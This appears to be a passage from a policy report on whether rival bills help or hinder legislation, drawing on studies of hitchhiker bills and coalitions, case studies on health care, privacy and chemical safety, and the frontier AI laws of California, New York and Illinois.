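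A sponsor's bill can fail even if its policy later becomes law through another bill. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes a car safety bill by Senator Abraham Ribicoff that stalled in the Commerce Committee despite having 12 cosponsors. Early the next year, the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill using much of Ribicoff's language, and it became law in 1966. The same could happen to AI bills from the 119th Congress after Democrats take over the committees in January 2027. A new chair might revive a failed proposal under another name or prefer a different proposal.

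Having two bills on a subject seems to help when they are companion bills. Kirkland and Kroeger (2018), in *Companion Bills and Cross-Chamber Collaboration in the U.S. Congress*, collected every pair introduced from 2009 to 2012 and found that a House bill was more likely to receive support in the House if it had a Senate companion. One sponsor in each pair may lose credit for a law, but the pair shows that the idea has support in both chambers.

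Some of this advantage may come from the sponsors, who tended to be senior members with safe seats. Sponsors of companion bills have also already agreed on a text, unlike the sponsors of rival AI bills. The study is better evidence for agreeing on a text before introducing it than for introducing more bills.

In environmental policy, where many committees share responsibility, bills sent to more than one committee were more likely to receive attention and get through committee, according to *Winnowing in Environmental Policy* (2008). This may be because important bills are broad enough to involve several committees. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI bills will fail just because the commerce, judiciary and energy committees all have a claim to them.

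### What happens to the text of failed bills

Rival bills are more useful if their provisions can survive the bills' defeat, and provisions often do. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, searched two decades of laws for hitchhiker bills, which become law as part of other bills. They compared texts by computer, much as plagiarism-detection software does. In their LegBranch article, they report that about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

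When Casas and colleagues also counted hitchhikers as successes, the number of members with at least one success doubled. The additional successes went disproportionately to minority-party members and members without leadership posts. The count leaves out bills that passed only in part and bills whose text became law in a later Congress, so it probably understates how much text survives.

Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, found that the number of Senate bills that got past committee and became law inside other measures rose from 36 (7% of those that got past committee) in the 2017–2018 Congress to 102 (18%) in 2021–2022. Another 29% became law on their own in 2021–2022, so nearly half of the bills that got this far succeeded in some form. Committees tend to advance bills that can pass, so an AI bill that a chair forced through on a party-line vote would probably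 have worse odds. Across both chambers, more bills now become law inside other measures than alone, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, although the pattern varies a lot by subject.

AI provisions could also pass as part of a defense or spending bill. Casas and colleagues suggest that hitchhikers, bills enacted as part of other bills, are judged more fairly on their merits because they are less visible. This might help a testing program or a definition of a frontier developer, but it would be much less likely to help preemption, which governors, companies and safety groups all watch for. The Senate rejected the 2025 moratorium even though it was also part of a large bill.

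Wilkerson and colleagues examined in more detail how rival bills can contribute to one law. They compared the Affordable Care Act, section by section, with other bills from the same Congress. They borrowed an algorithm that geneticists use to find similar stretches of DNA. It finds long passages that match closely, even if the wording differs slightly. To check it, they had people judge 3,400 pairs of passages. The method found 97% of the pairs that shared a policy idea, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong, mostly because of standard legal wording. They then improved the filter for such wording.

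Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched text in 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. One matching section, which required employers to give nursing mothers breaks to express milk, had appeared in identical bills from a Democratic senator and a Democratic representative. A section on nursing homes resembled a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley, who had worked on the subject for years. Matching text does not prove that one bill inspired another, because both may have a common source. The inference is fairly safe for this law because the bill that became the act was originally about mortgages for members of the armed forces and contained no health policy.

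This is good evidence that failed bills can supply text for a successful one, but weaker evidence that they help it pass. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the earlier bills that matched the act, yet no Republican voted for it. Democrats could pass it without Republican votes because they held 60 Senate seats when the bill first passed the Senate. With at most 56 seats in 2027, they would need an AI bill whose borrowed provisions also won some Republican votes.

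Failed proposals may not stay useful for long. The Center for Effective Lawmaking summarizes a study in which Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first appearance in Congress. Ideas that lingered on the agenda usually stayed there for only a few years. Most of the ideas in these laws had appeared in earlier bills, but about 15% were added near the end of the process. Old text on AI may lose its value even sooner, because thresholds based on computing power can go out of date quickly.

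### Lobbying coalitions

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. Most issues had only two sides, one of which usually defended the status quo. Several years without a federal AI law are therefore normal for a contested subject and don't need a special explanation such as rivalry between bills.

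Other studies examine which coalitions influence legislation. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, studied lobbying over the 1996 welfare reform and found that groups gained influence by working with unlikely partners. Legislators learn more from a joint endorsement by groups that usually disagree than from one by close allies. Lorenz (2020), in *Prioritized Interests*, found a similar pattern in Congress more broadly. Committees were more likely to consider bills backed by diverse interests, while the number of groups and their campaign contributions made no clear difference.

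In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions had an advantage on salient issues but not on obscure ones. A diverse coalition can show policymakers that a proposal has broad support, but its members also need time to agree on what to ask for. By September 2026, AI safety was salient enough that the benefit could plausibly outweigh this drawback.

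*Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012) found that coalitions had more influence on federal agencies' rules when they were larger and when their members sent a consistent message. Agencies don't need 60 Senate votes to issue a rule, so the finding may not apply fully to Congress. But it supports the concern that safety groups weaken each other when they back different bills.

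These studies suggest that the number of AI bills matters less than whether rival sponsors split an otherwise united coalition. Ten safety groups endorsing a bill might impress a committee less than one safety group, one union and one AI company. A rival bill would do the most damage if it drew away the only partner of a given kind, such as the coalition's only union. The evidence is again mostly correlational, though, and groups may join a coalition because its bill already looks likely to pass.

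### Radical proposals

Evidence from the civil rights movement gives some support to the idea that radicals can help moderates. Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, examined the income of seven major organizations from 1957 to 1970. Outside donations to moderate groups rose as other parts of the movement became more radical, and Haines concluded that donors were partly responding to the radicals. But salience is a possible confounder here too, since donations could have risen because the whole movement was getting more attention.

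Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who hears about the radicals. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

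This is a problem for the argument that Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence makes milder AI bills easier to pass, because the ban is a radical demand made through an ordinary tactic, introducing a bill. The participants were also members of the public judging activist groups, whereas a senator judging a bill has to think about party leaders, companies and the next election. The experiments also didn't test whether companies would support a milder law to prevent a ban.

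## What happened to rival bills on health care, privacy and chemicals?

Three episodes in Congress show, in more detail than statistics on thousands of bills can, how legislators behave when serious bills compete for the same votes. Several health care bills competed in 1993 and 1994, and none became law. In 2022, leaders of both parties combined most of what they wanted on consumer privacy in one bill, but it did not become law. A chemical safety bill that included many of its critics' demands passed in 2016. How to treat state law was among the hardest questions in the privacy and chemicals disputes, as it is for AI bills.

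### Health care, 1993–1994

On September 22, 1993, President Bill Clinton asked Congress to guarantee health insurance to every American. His party had a majority in both chambers, including 56 Senate seats. His plan had three main rivals:

| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would expand coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton plan | Democratic leaders in both chambers | Employers pay most of the premium, and the government limits how fast premiums rise |
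| Cooper bill | Reps. Jim Cooper (Democrat) and Fred Grandy (Republican) | Subsidies and purchasing groups, with no requirement to buy or provide insurance |
| Chafee bill | Sen. John Chafee (Republican) | Individuals must eventually buy insurance, with subsidies for those who need them |
| Single-payer bill | Rep. Jim McDermott and Sen. Paul Wellstone (Democrats) | The government insures everyone and pays for it with taxes |

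The sponsors disagreed about whether the law had to cover everyone, who should pay, and how far the government should control costs. Democrats were divided. About 90 House members cosponsored the single-payer bill, while Cooper's bill appealed to conservative Democrats who disliked the president's. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, cosponsored Chafee's bill.

The committees backed different approaches. In June and July 1994, the Senate Labor Committee approved a version of the Clinton plan 11 to 6, and the House Ways and Means Committee approved a different version 20 to 18. The Senate Finance Committee voted 12 to 8 for a bill that did not require employers to pay for coverage. John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, could not find a majority for any bill. Democratic leaders in each chamber then wrote new bills, and a bipartisan group around Chafee began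 writing another. Senate Majority Leader George Mitchell gave up on September 26, before either chamber had voted on passage.

One explanation for the failure is that, with rival bills available, a member could cosponsor a moderate one, tell voters that he or she supported reform, and never vote for anything that might pass. Interest groups could use the rival bills in a similar way. In February 1994 the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, endorsed the Cooper bill as a starting point, so it could reject the president's plan without opposing reform altogether.

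Dole's behavior partly fits this explanation. He voted against the Finance Committee's bill even after the committee dropped the employer requirement, and by then he was promoting a narrower bill that required nothing of employers or individuals. He had probably not been holding out for the Chafee bill, since he moved away from it too. If he would have opposed any plan that could pass, the Chafee bill only made his opposition look better. The same may be true of the Business Roundtable, whose members had their own reasons to dislike limits on premiums.

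Party strategy explains Dole's retreat more directly. In December 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol urged his party to defeat the Clinton plan outright, because a successful program would win voters back to the Democrats. *The Time is Never Ripe* (Skocpol, 1995) treats the conservative backlash against the plan as part of a long history of failed attempts at universal insurance. In her 1996 book *Boomerang*, Skocpol also points to the federal deficit, the distrust of government left by the Reagan years, and the time Clinton spent on a trade agreement that antagonized unions and liberals.

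Jacob Hacker's *The Road to Nowhere* (1997) looks at how Clinton chose his health care plan. The plan tried to merge rival ideas by combining competition between private insurers, which conservatives liked, with a government limit on spending, which liberals liked. Its designers hoped that both groups would accept it, but it failed partly because many people on each side objected to the half that the other side liked.

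Steinmo and Watts (1994), in *It's the Institutions, Stupid!*, blamed the structure of American government for Congress's inability to pass comprehensive health care reform. They deserve some credit for making this argument while most people still expected reform to pass. The version that Steinmo and Watts (1995) published after the plan's defeat argues that American institutions made success impossible by giving enormous power to interest groups that refuse to compromise. That claim was too strong, because Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 under much the same institutions. But Democrats had 60 Senate seats for part of that effort, four more than they had in 1994.

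Rivalry is therefore not needed to explain the outcome. Even a single Democratic bill would have needed Republican votes, and Republican leaders had decided not to supply them. The rival bills did delay Democrats, who did not agree on a bill until about three months before the midterm elections. An earlier agreement might have helped, while Republican moderates were still willing to bargain.

### Consumer privacy, 2019–2026

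The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data. California enacted a general privacy law for its residents in 2018, and the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee then wrote rival federal proposals. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair, circulated a draft in November 2019, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, introduced her bill six days later.

The two had a lot in common. The Congressional Research Service's *Watching the Watchers* (2020) compared six proposals from that winter and found that five would give people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data. The main disagreements were over state laws and whether individuals could sue companies. *Bridging the gaps* (Kerry, Morris and colleagues, 2020) also found considerable agreement between the parties, but little movement on the most polarized issues.

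The dispute over lawsuits had already blocked a privacy bill in Washington State, so disagreements like this can stop a bill even in a legislature without the Senate's 60-vote rule.

Congress considered three more major bills over the next seven years:

| Proposal | Effect on state privacy laws | Could individuals sue? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell bill (2019) | Floor | Yes | Introduced |
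| Wicker draft (2019) | Ceiling | No | Circulated as a draft |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Ceiling with exceptions | Yes, after two years | Approved by a House committee, 53–2 |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Ceiling with exceptions | Yes, immediately | Full committee markup canceled |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Ceiling | No | Subcommittee hearing |

Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022) describes how the two parties merged their privacy proposals that year. House Republicans released a draft that narrowed the parties' differences on civil rights and preemption. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, built on it, and committee leaders used their agreement as a template. The resulting bill included private lawsuits, which Republicans accepted, and a federal ceiling on state privacy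 rules, which Democrats accepted.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have exempted 16 categories of state law from preemption, and some individual statutes, such as an Illinois law on biometric data. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican. Wicker promoted it in the Senate. The House committee approved it on July 20, 2022, and 48 public interest groups later urged the House to move it forward.

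This is fairly good evidence that rival bills can lead to a better one. Each side had published what it wanted, and negotiators then traded the two most contested provisions. In 2019 Wicker had wanted no private lawsuits, but in 2022 he supported a bill that allowed them.

However, the committee vote overstated the bill's support. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to let states pass stricter privacy laws than the federal one, but only the committee's California members voted for it. She then cast one of the two votes against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* reported that Doris Matsui, another Californian, voted yes but said she would oppose the bill on the House floor unless it changed. Her yes vote could keep negotiations going without committing her to the final bill.

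The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) reported that Pallone feared losing the Republicans if he gave the Californians the floor they wanted. The committee instead gave California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal law. That did not satisfy House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. She responded to the bill in a September 1 statement, listed in her office's *Press Releases* (2022), and the Los Angeles Times reported her saying that California had to be able to keep the country's strongest privacy rights. The bill never got a floor vote.

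The federal bill was probably not weaker overall than California's law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites a chart in which three advocacy groups compared the two on 25 points. They rated the federal bill stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two, and the rest roughly equal. These groups favored the bill, so they may have been generous. But even a stronger federal standard would have limited what California could do next. Pelosi wanted states to be able to respond to rapid changes in technology, and California's attorney general and nine others made the same argument in a letter to Congress. The bill's exceptions for particular state laws did little to address this concern.

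**Cantwell's opposition.** The bill was also in trouble in the Senate, where Cantwell now chaired the Commerce Committee. In June she said that the bill had "major enforcement holes" and that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer would not bring it up, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* (2022). Schumer's office said he would support a bill if the senior Democrat and Republican on both committees agreed to it, which in effect gave Cantwell a veto. She still opposed the bill after the House committee's vote, according to IAPP's *Cantwell holds firm American Data Privacy and Protection Act opposition* (2022).

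By then the two sides were much closer than in 2019. Brookings, which supported the House bill, found that the bill treated state law in nearly the same way as Cantwell's latest draft. House negotiators had also cut the delay before people could sue from four years to two. The remaining disagreements were mostly about details, such as which claims companies could force into private arbitration.

Under the war-of-attrition model, bills this similar should not cause a long standoff, but Cantwell held out. She may have cared a lot about the details, or thought she could still get better terms. She might also have wanted a bill of her own, although her committee did not take hers up when it approved two children's privacy bills that July.

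In April 2024, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released the American Privacy Rights Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes as borrowing heavily from the 2022 bill. The new bill would have let people sue immediately, so Cantwell had gained something by waiting. But it no longer expressly preserved the Illinois biometric law, although people could still obtain that law's remedies in some cases. Republicans had also taken control of the House in the meantime, which made even a modest improvement harder to pass.

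Cantwell's support for the 2024 privacy bill removed the main Senate obstacle of 2022, but the bill still collapsed. At a House hearing that April, every witness agreed that it was the best chance of getting something done. But the compromise on state law still drew objections from both sides. California's privacy agency wanted the bill to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that it preempted too little state law.

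In June, negotiators removed the civil rights protections, which arguably favored Republicans. Civil rights groups then called for a delay, and many Republicans still objected to private lawsuits. On June 27, five minutes before the Energy and Commerce Committee was due to amend and vote on the bill, staff announced that the meeting was canceled. According to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had met the committee's Republicans the night before without its chair, McMorris Rodgers. CyberScoop's *House panel abruptly cancels federal privacy bill vote* reported that civil rights groups celebrated the cancellation.

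Rivalry between bills does not explain this failure well, because the main rival sponsors were now on the same side. Removing the civil rights provisions also shows a risk of bargaining, since it lost the bill some support on the left without securing the Republican leaders' support.

House Republicans wrote the next major bill, the 2026 SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. Duball's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* called this a notable departure from the two previous attempts. The bill would allow no private lawsuits and would replace the states' comprehensive privacy laws with a single federal standard. Brookings had predicted in late 2022 that if the compromise died, a Republican House would probably write a bill with weaker privacy protections and more preemption.

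ITIF, a technology policy think tank, defends the new bill in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) as closer to the laws that states of both parties have adopted. It also thinks the exceptions in the earlier bills undermined the purpose of preemption. Democrats saw the new bill as a worse trade. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that at a June hearing, Pallone called the bill's preemption "sweeping" and objected that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. In 2022 he had defended a federal ceiling against objections from California Democrats. He apparently would accept preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules and private lawsuits.

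In July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). One expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the chance of a comprehensive privacy law that year "vanishingly small".

Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the 2022 bill left committee, and 22 had them by June 2026. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal standard, but it also gives another state's legislators and attorney general something to protect. One lawyer Quinlan interviewed said past bills had failed after lawmakers from California and other states opposed preempting their laws. If that is right, the delay has probably made a federal ceiling harder to pass.

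### Chemicals, 2013–2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals, but made that power hard to use. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos. States such as California then adopted their own restrictions. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, spent years introducing bills to strengthen the federal law without Republican support.

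In May 2013 Lautenberg and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, agreed on a weaker bill. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations. The bill would have let EPA decisions override both existing and new state restrictions. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat who chaired the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, strongly opposed this, and her committee did not vote on the bill in that Congress.

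Republicans won the Senate in November 2014, and James Inhofe replaced Boxer as committee chair. In March 2015 Udall and Vitter introduced a revised bill. Two days later, Boxer and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival that would have left states free to set stricter rules and pushed the EPA to act quickly on asbestos. Boxer no longer controlled the committee's agenda, so her bill had little chance of being the one it advanced.

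Three other Democrats on the committee, Sheldon Whitehouse, Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker, negotiated changes to the Udall-Vitter bill, including more room for states to act. They then voted for it, and the committee approved it 15 to 5 in April. Markey endorsed it that October after further changes.

The House passed a narrower bill 398 to 1 in June 2015. It would have preempted state restrictions only after the EPA made a final decision on a chemical, while the Senate bill would also have stopped states from acting during the agency's review. The Senate passed its version by voice vote in December. After months of negotiation, the House approved a combined text 403 to 12 in May 2016, and the Senate accepted it by voice vote in June. President Obama signed it as the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act.

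The final agreement treated existing and future state rules differently:

| State rule | What happens under the 2016 act |
|---|---|
| Restriction on a chemical adopted before April 22, 2016 | Stays in force |
| Action under certain older laws, such as California's Proposition 65 on toxic warnings | Remains allowed, even if the action is new |
| New restriction on a high-priority chemical while the EPA evaluates its risks | Generally barred until the evaluation ends or its deadline passes |
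| Later restriction on a chemical after the EPA regulates it or finds no unreasonable risk | Generally barred for the uses and risks the EPA considered |
| Restriction on a chemical the EPA has not taken up | Remains allowed |

The agreement let states with strict rules keep those they had already adopted, and states can also apply for waivers. Companies got some protection from new state rules, but only for chemicals the EPA had dealt with. The privacy bills offered California less protection for its existing rules, since they would largely have displaced its main privacy law. Such a bargain may also be easier to write for chemicals, because the EPA reviews them one at a time, while a general privacy law covers many subjects as soon as it takes effect.

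The Boxer-Markey bill may have improved the Udall-Vitter bill, and Markey's switch is what we would expect if it had. The rival bill gave Democrats a clear list of demands, and Boxer eventually supported the final text after taking part in the negotiations. But the Udall-Vitter sponsors needed Democratic votes to reach 60 anyway, so Whitehouse, Merkley and Booker could have demanded many of the same changes without a second bill.

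The coalition behind the bill probably mattered too. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, supported the bill partly to escape a growing patchwork of state rules, a case of defensive preemption. The Environmental Defense Fund also supported it, while several other environmental groups opposed the early versions. Support from both groups fits the research on unlikely allies, but it did not get the bill through Boxer's committee in 2013 or 2014.

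### Comparing the cases

| | Health care | Privacy | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | Clinton, Cooper, Chafee and single-payer bills | Cantwell and Wicker proposals | Udall-Vitter and Boxer-Markey bills |
| Merger | Attempted late, without success | Mostly achieved in 2022, then abandoned by 2026 | Achieved through amendments in 2015 and 2016 |
| Settlement on state law | Not the main dispute | Ceiling with exceptions, which California rejected | Existing rules kept, some future rules barred |
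| Leadership support | Democratic leaders in favor, Republican leaders opposed | Missing in the Senate in 2022 and in both years in the House | Enough in both chambers from 2015 |
| Outcome | No law | No law by late 2026 | Law in 2016 |

Merging rival bills was not enough to pass a privacy law, and a serious rival bill did not prevent a chemicals law. In both cases, a Senate committee chair who objected to the leading bill was able to stop it. On chemicals, an election removed Boxer as chair. On privacy, Cantwell reached an agreement with the other side in 2024, but by then her support was no longer enough because House Republican leaders objected.

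The cases are much less useful for estimating how often rivalry helps or hurts. They were chosen for their different outcomes, so their one-in-three success rate doesn't indicate the usual odds. They also differ in too many other ways to show how much the settlement over state law mattered. The Clinton plan would have reorganized about a seventh of the economy, while the chemicals bill had the industry's support and amended a law that an agency already enforced.

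The comparison also depends on when one makes it. At the end of 2014, the chemicals bill had made less progress than the 2022 privacy bill later would. It had lost its original Democratic sponsor, faced a hostile committee chair and had never received a committee vote.

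## How did state laws on frontier AI come to follow one model?

California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier AI between September 2025 and July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws share the "same core regulatory template", which is built around published safety frameworks and incident reports. All three are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

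Most of these bills came one after another, so they did not compete for votes the way the 1994 health care bills did. They are better evidence on whether a failed bill helps the next one. Illinois also had competing bills pending at the same time, one of which would have limited developers' liability.

### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*,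 a think tank's comparison of six state bills with European and voluntary rules, even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found these requirements too burdensome.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did venture capital firms and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would slow innovation, discourage companies from releasing models for free download, and regulate a matter that should be left to the federal government. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported it, and so did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed.

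Both chambers passed California's SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules to large models whether or not they were put to risky uses.

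Taken at face value, Newsom's first objection implied that the law should cover more models. Yet the law he signed a year later also covered only very large models, and it put its main duties only on very large companies. An early draft partly addressed his concern by directing the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers might create a catastrophic risk, but the final text dropped that clause. The objection about small models therefore probably doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill and signed the 2025 one, and the much lower cost to developers is a better explanation.

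### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and testing by outside experts.

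*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces the logic of the later California law to this report. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. It requires them to disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check what they say. The disclosures are also meant to give legislators better information for the next law.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, pending in 2025. In July he amended it to add transparency duties in line with the report. The changes from SB 1047 were large:

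- The shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the duties on computing companies were all gone.
- So were SB 1047's liability provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in July 2025 that the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan had all left them out.
- Mandatory outside evaluation went into the bill in July and came out again before the final vote. A developer only has to disclose whether it uses outside evaluators.

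Revisions made SB 53 broader. Its definition of catastrophic risk came to include loss of control over a model, and its casualty threshold fell from 100 people in earlier drafts to 50.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Anthropic, which had been lukewarm on SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Some critics of SB 1047 also softened. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" 2024 bill in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

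### New York's amendments

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener rewrote SB 53, so the act did not start as a copy of the California law. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon pass agreed amendments, as New York governors often do. The amendments replaced a test based on training cost with California's test based on company revenue. They also removed the ban on risky releases and the coverage of cheap "distilled" models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law also lacks the original bill's provisions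 for outside audits and for whistleblowers.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," in which the first state law that a governor and the main companies could accept became the benchmark for other states. The New York amendments fit this explanation well, because some of them broadened the law by adopting California's lower casualty threshold and its reference to loss of control. A governor who only wanted a weaker law would have had no reason to accept either change. New York also kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

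### Illinois and the liability shield

An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB3506* (2025), would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee in April 2025, and it got no further.

In February 2026 state senators had several frontier bills to choose from. The most controversial was SB 3444, sponsored by Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham, which Cutinello described in The Daily Line as "an initiative of OpenAI". Under the bill, a developer would not be liable if its model helped kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

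A developer could also satisfy the publication condition by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Ordinary negligence would not have been enough to make a developer liable. In Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026), one law professor said the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

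Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. SB 3261 would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. So the two companies backed bills that would have had opposite effects on developers' liability.

By mid-April, Cunningham himself wrote that sweeping liability relief for developers was "highly unlikely" to be in the final version. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that senators held two long hearings that month on nearly four dozen AI bills, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others negotiated in private. In May, Senate Democrats put the negotiated text into an existing bill, SB 315, which BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists as filed in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH".

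OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315. OpenAI also told the Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444, and that people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement (testimony reprinted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). This explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's April statement that it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available.

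SB 315 went to the House on May 21. The next day, the Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, and the bill did not become law. The House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

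Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, had earlier sponsored a stricter rival bill with child protection duties, but gave it up because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. SB 315 still included the yearly outside audit that California and New York had dropped. It also designated the same state emergency agency to receive incident reports as Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), another of Edly-Allen's bills that stalled in May. Some text from the failed bills was probably reused in SB 315.

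The contest in Illinois did not stop a law, apparently because hardly anyone there preferred no law to the other side's law. Even SB 3444's sponsor was ready to give up the part that made it a real alternative. The two Senate bills in the earlier example failed because 50 senators did prefer no law to the other side's.

It is less clear whether the contest helped. The outcry over the shield may have made OpenAI more eager to be seen supporting a safety bill, and the timing of its testimony fits that. But OpenAI had reason to like SB 315 even without the outcry, because it wanted states to have similar rules and the bill was close to laws it already had to prepare for.

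### The bills side by side

| Bill | Coverage | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no unreasonably risky releases | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | Attorney general |
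| SB 53, California (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York (as passed in June 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Safety protocol, no unreasonably risky releases | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
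| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Similar to SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Similar to SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection, yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

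It is hard to say how many models these laws cover. In May 2026, CSIS used public estimates to count three models above 10²⁶ operations, all released in 2025. The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Until then, only California's is in force. There is little evidence yet about how well any of the three laws works.

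### States that did not pass a frontier law

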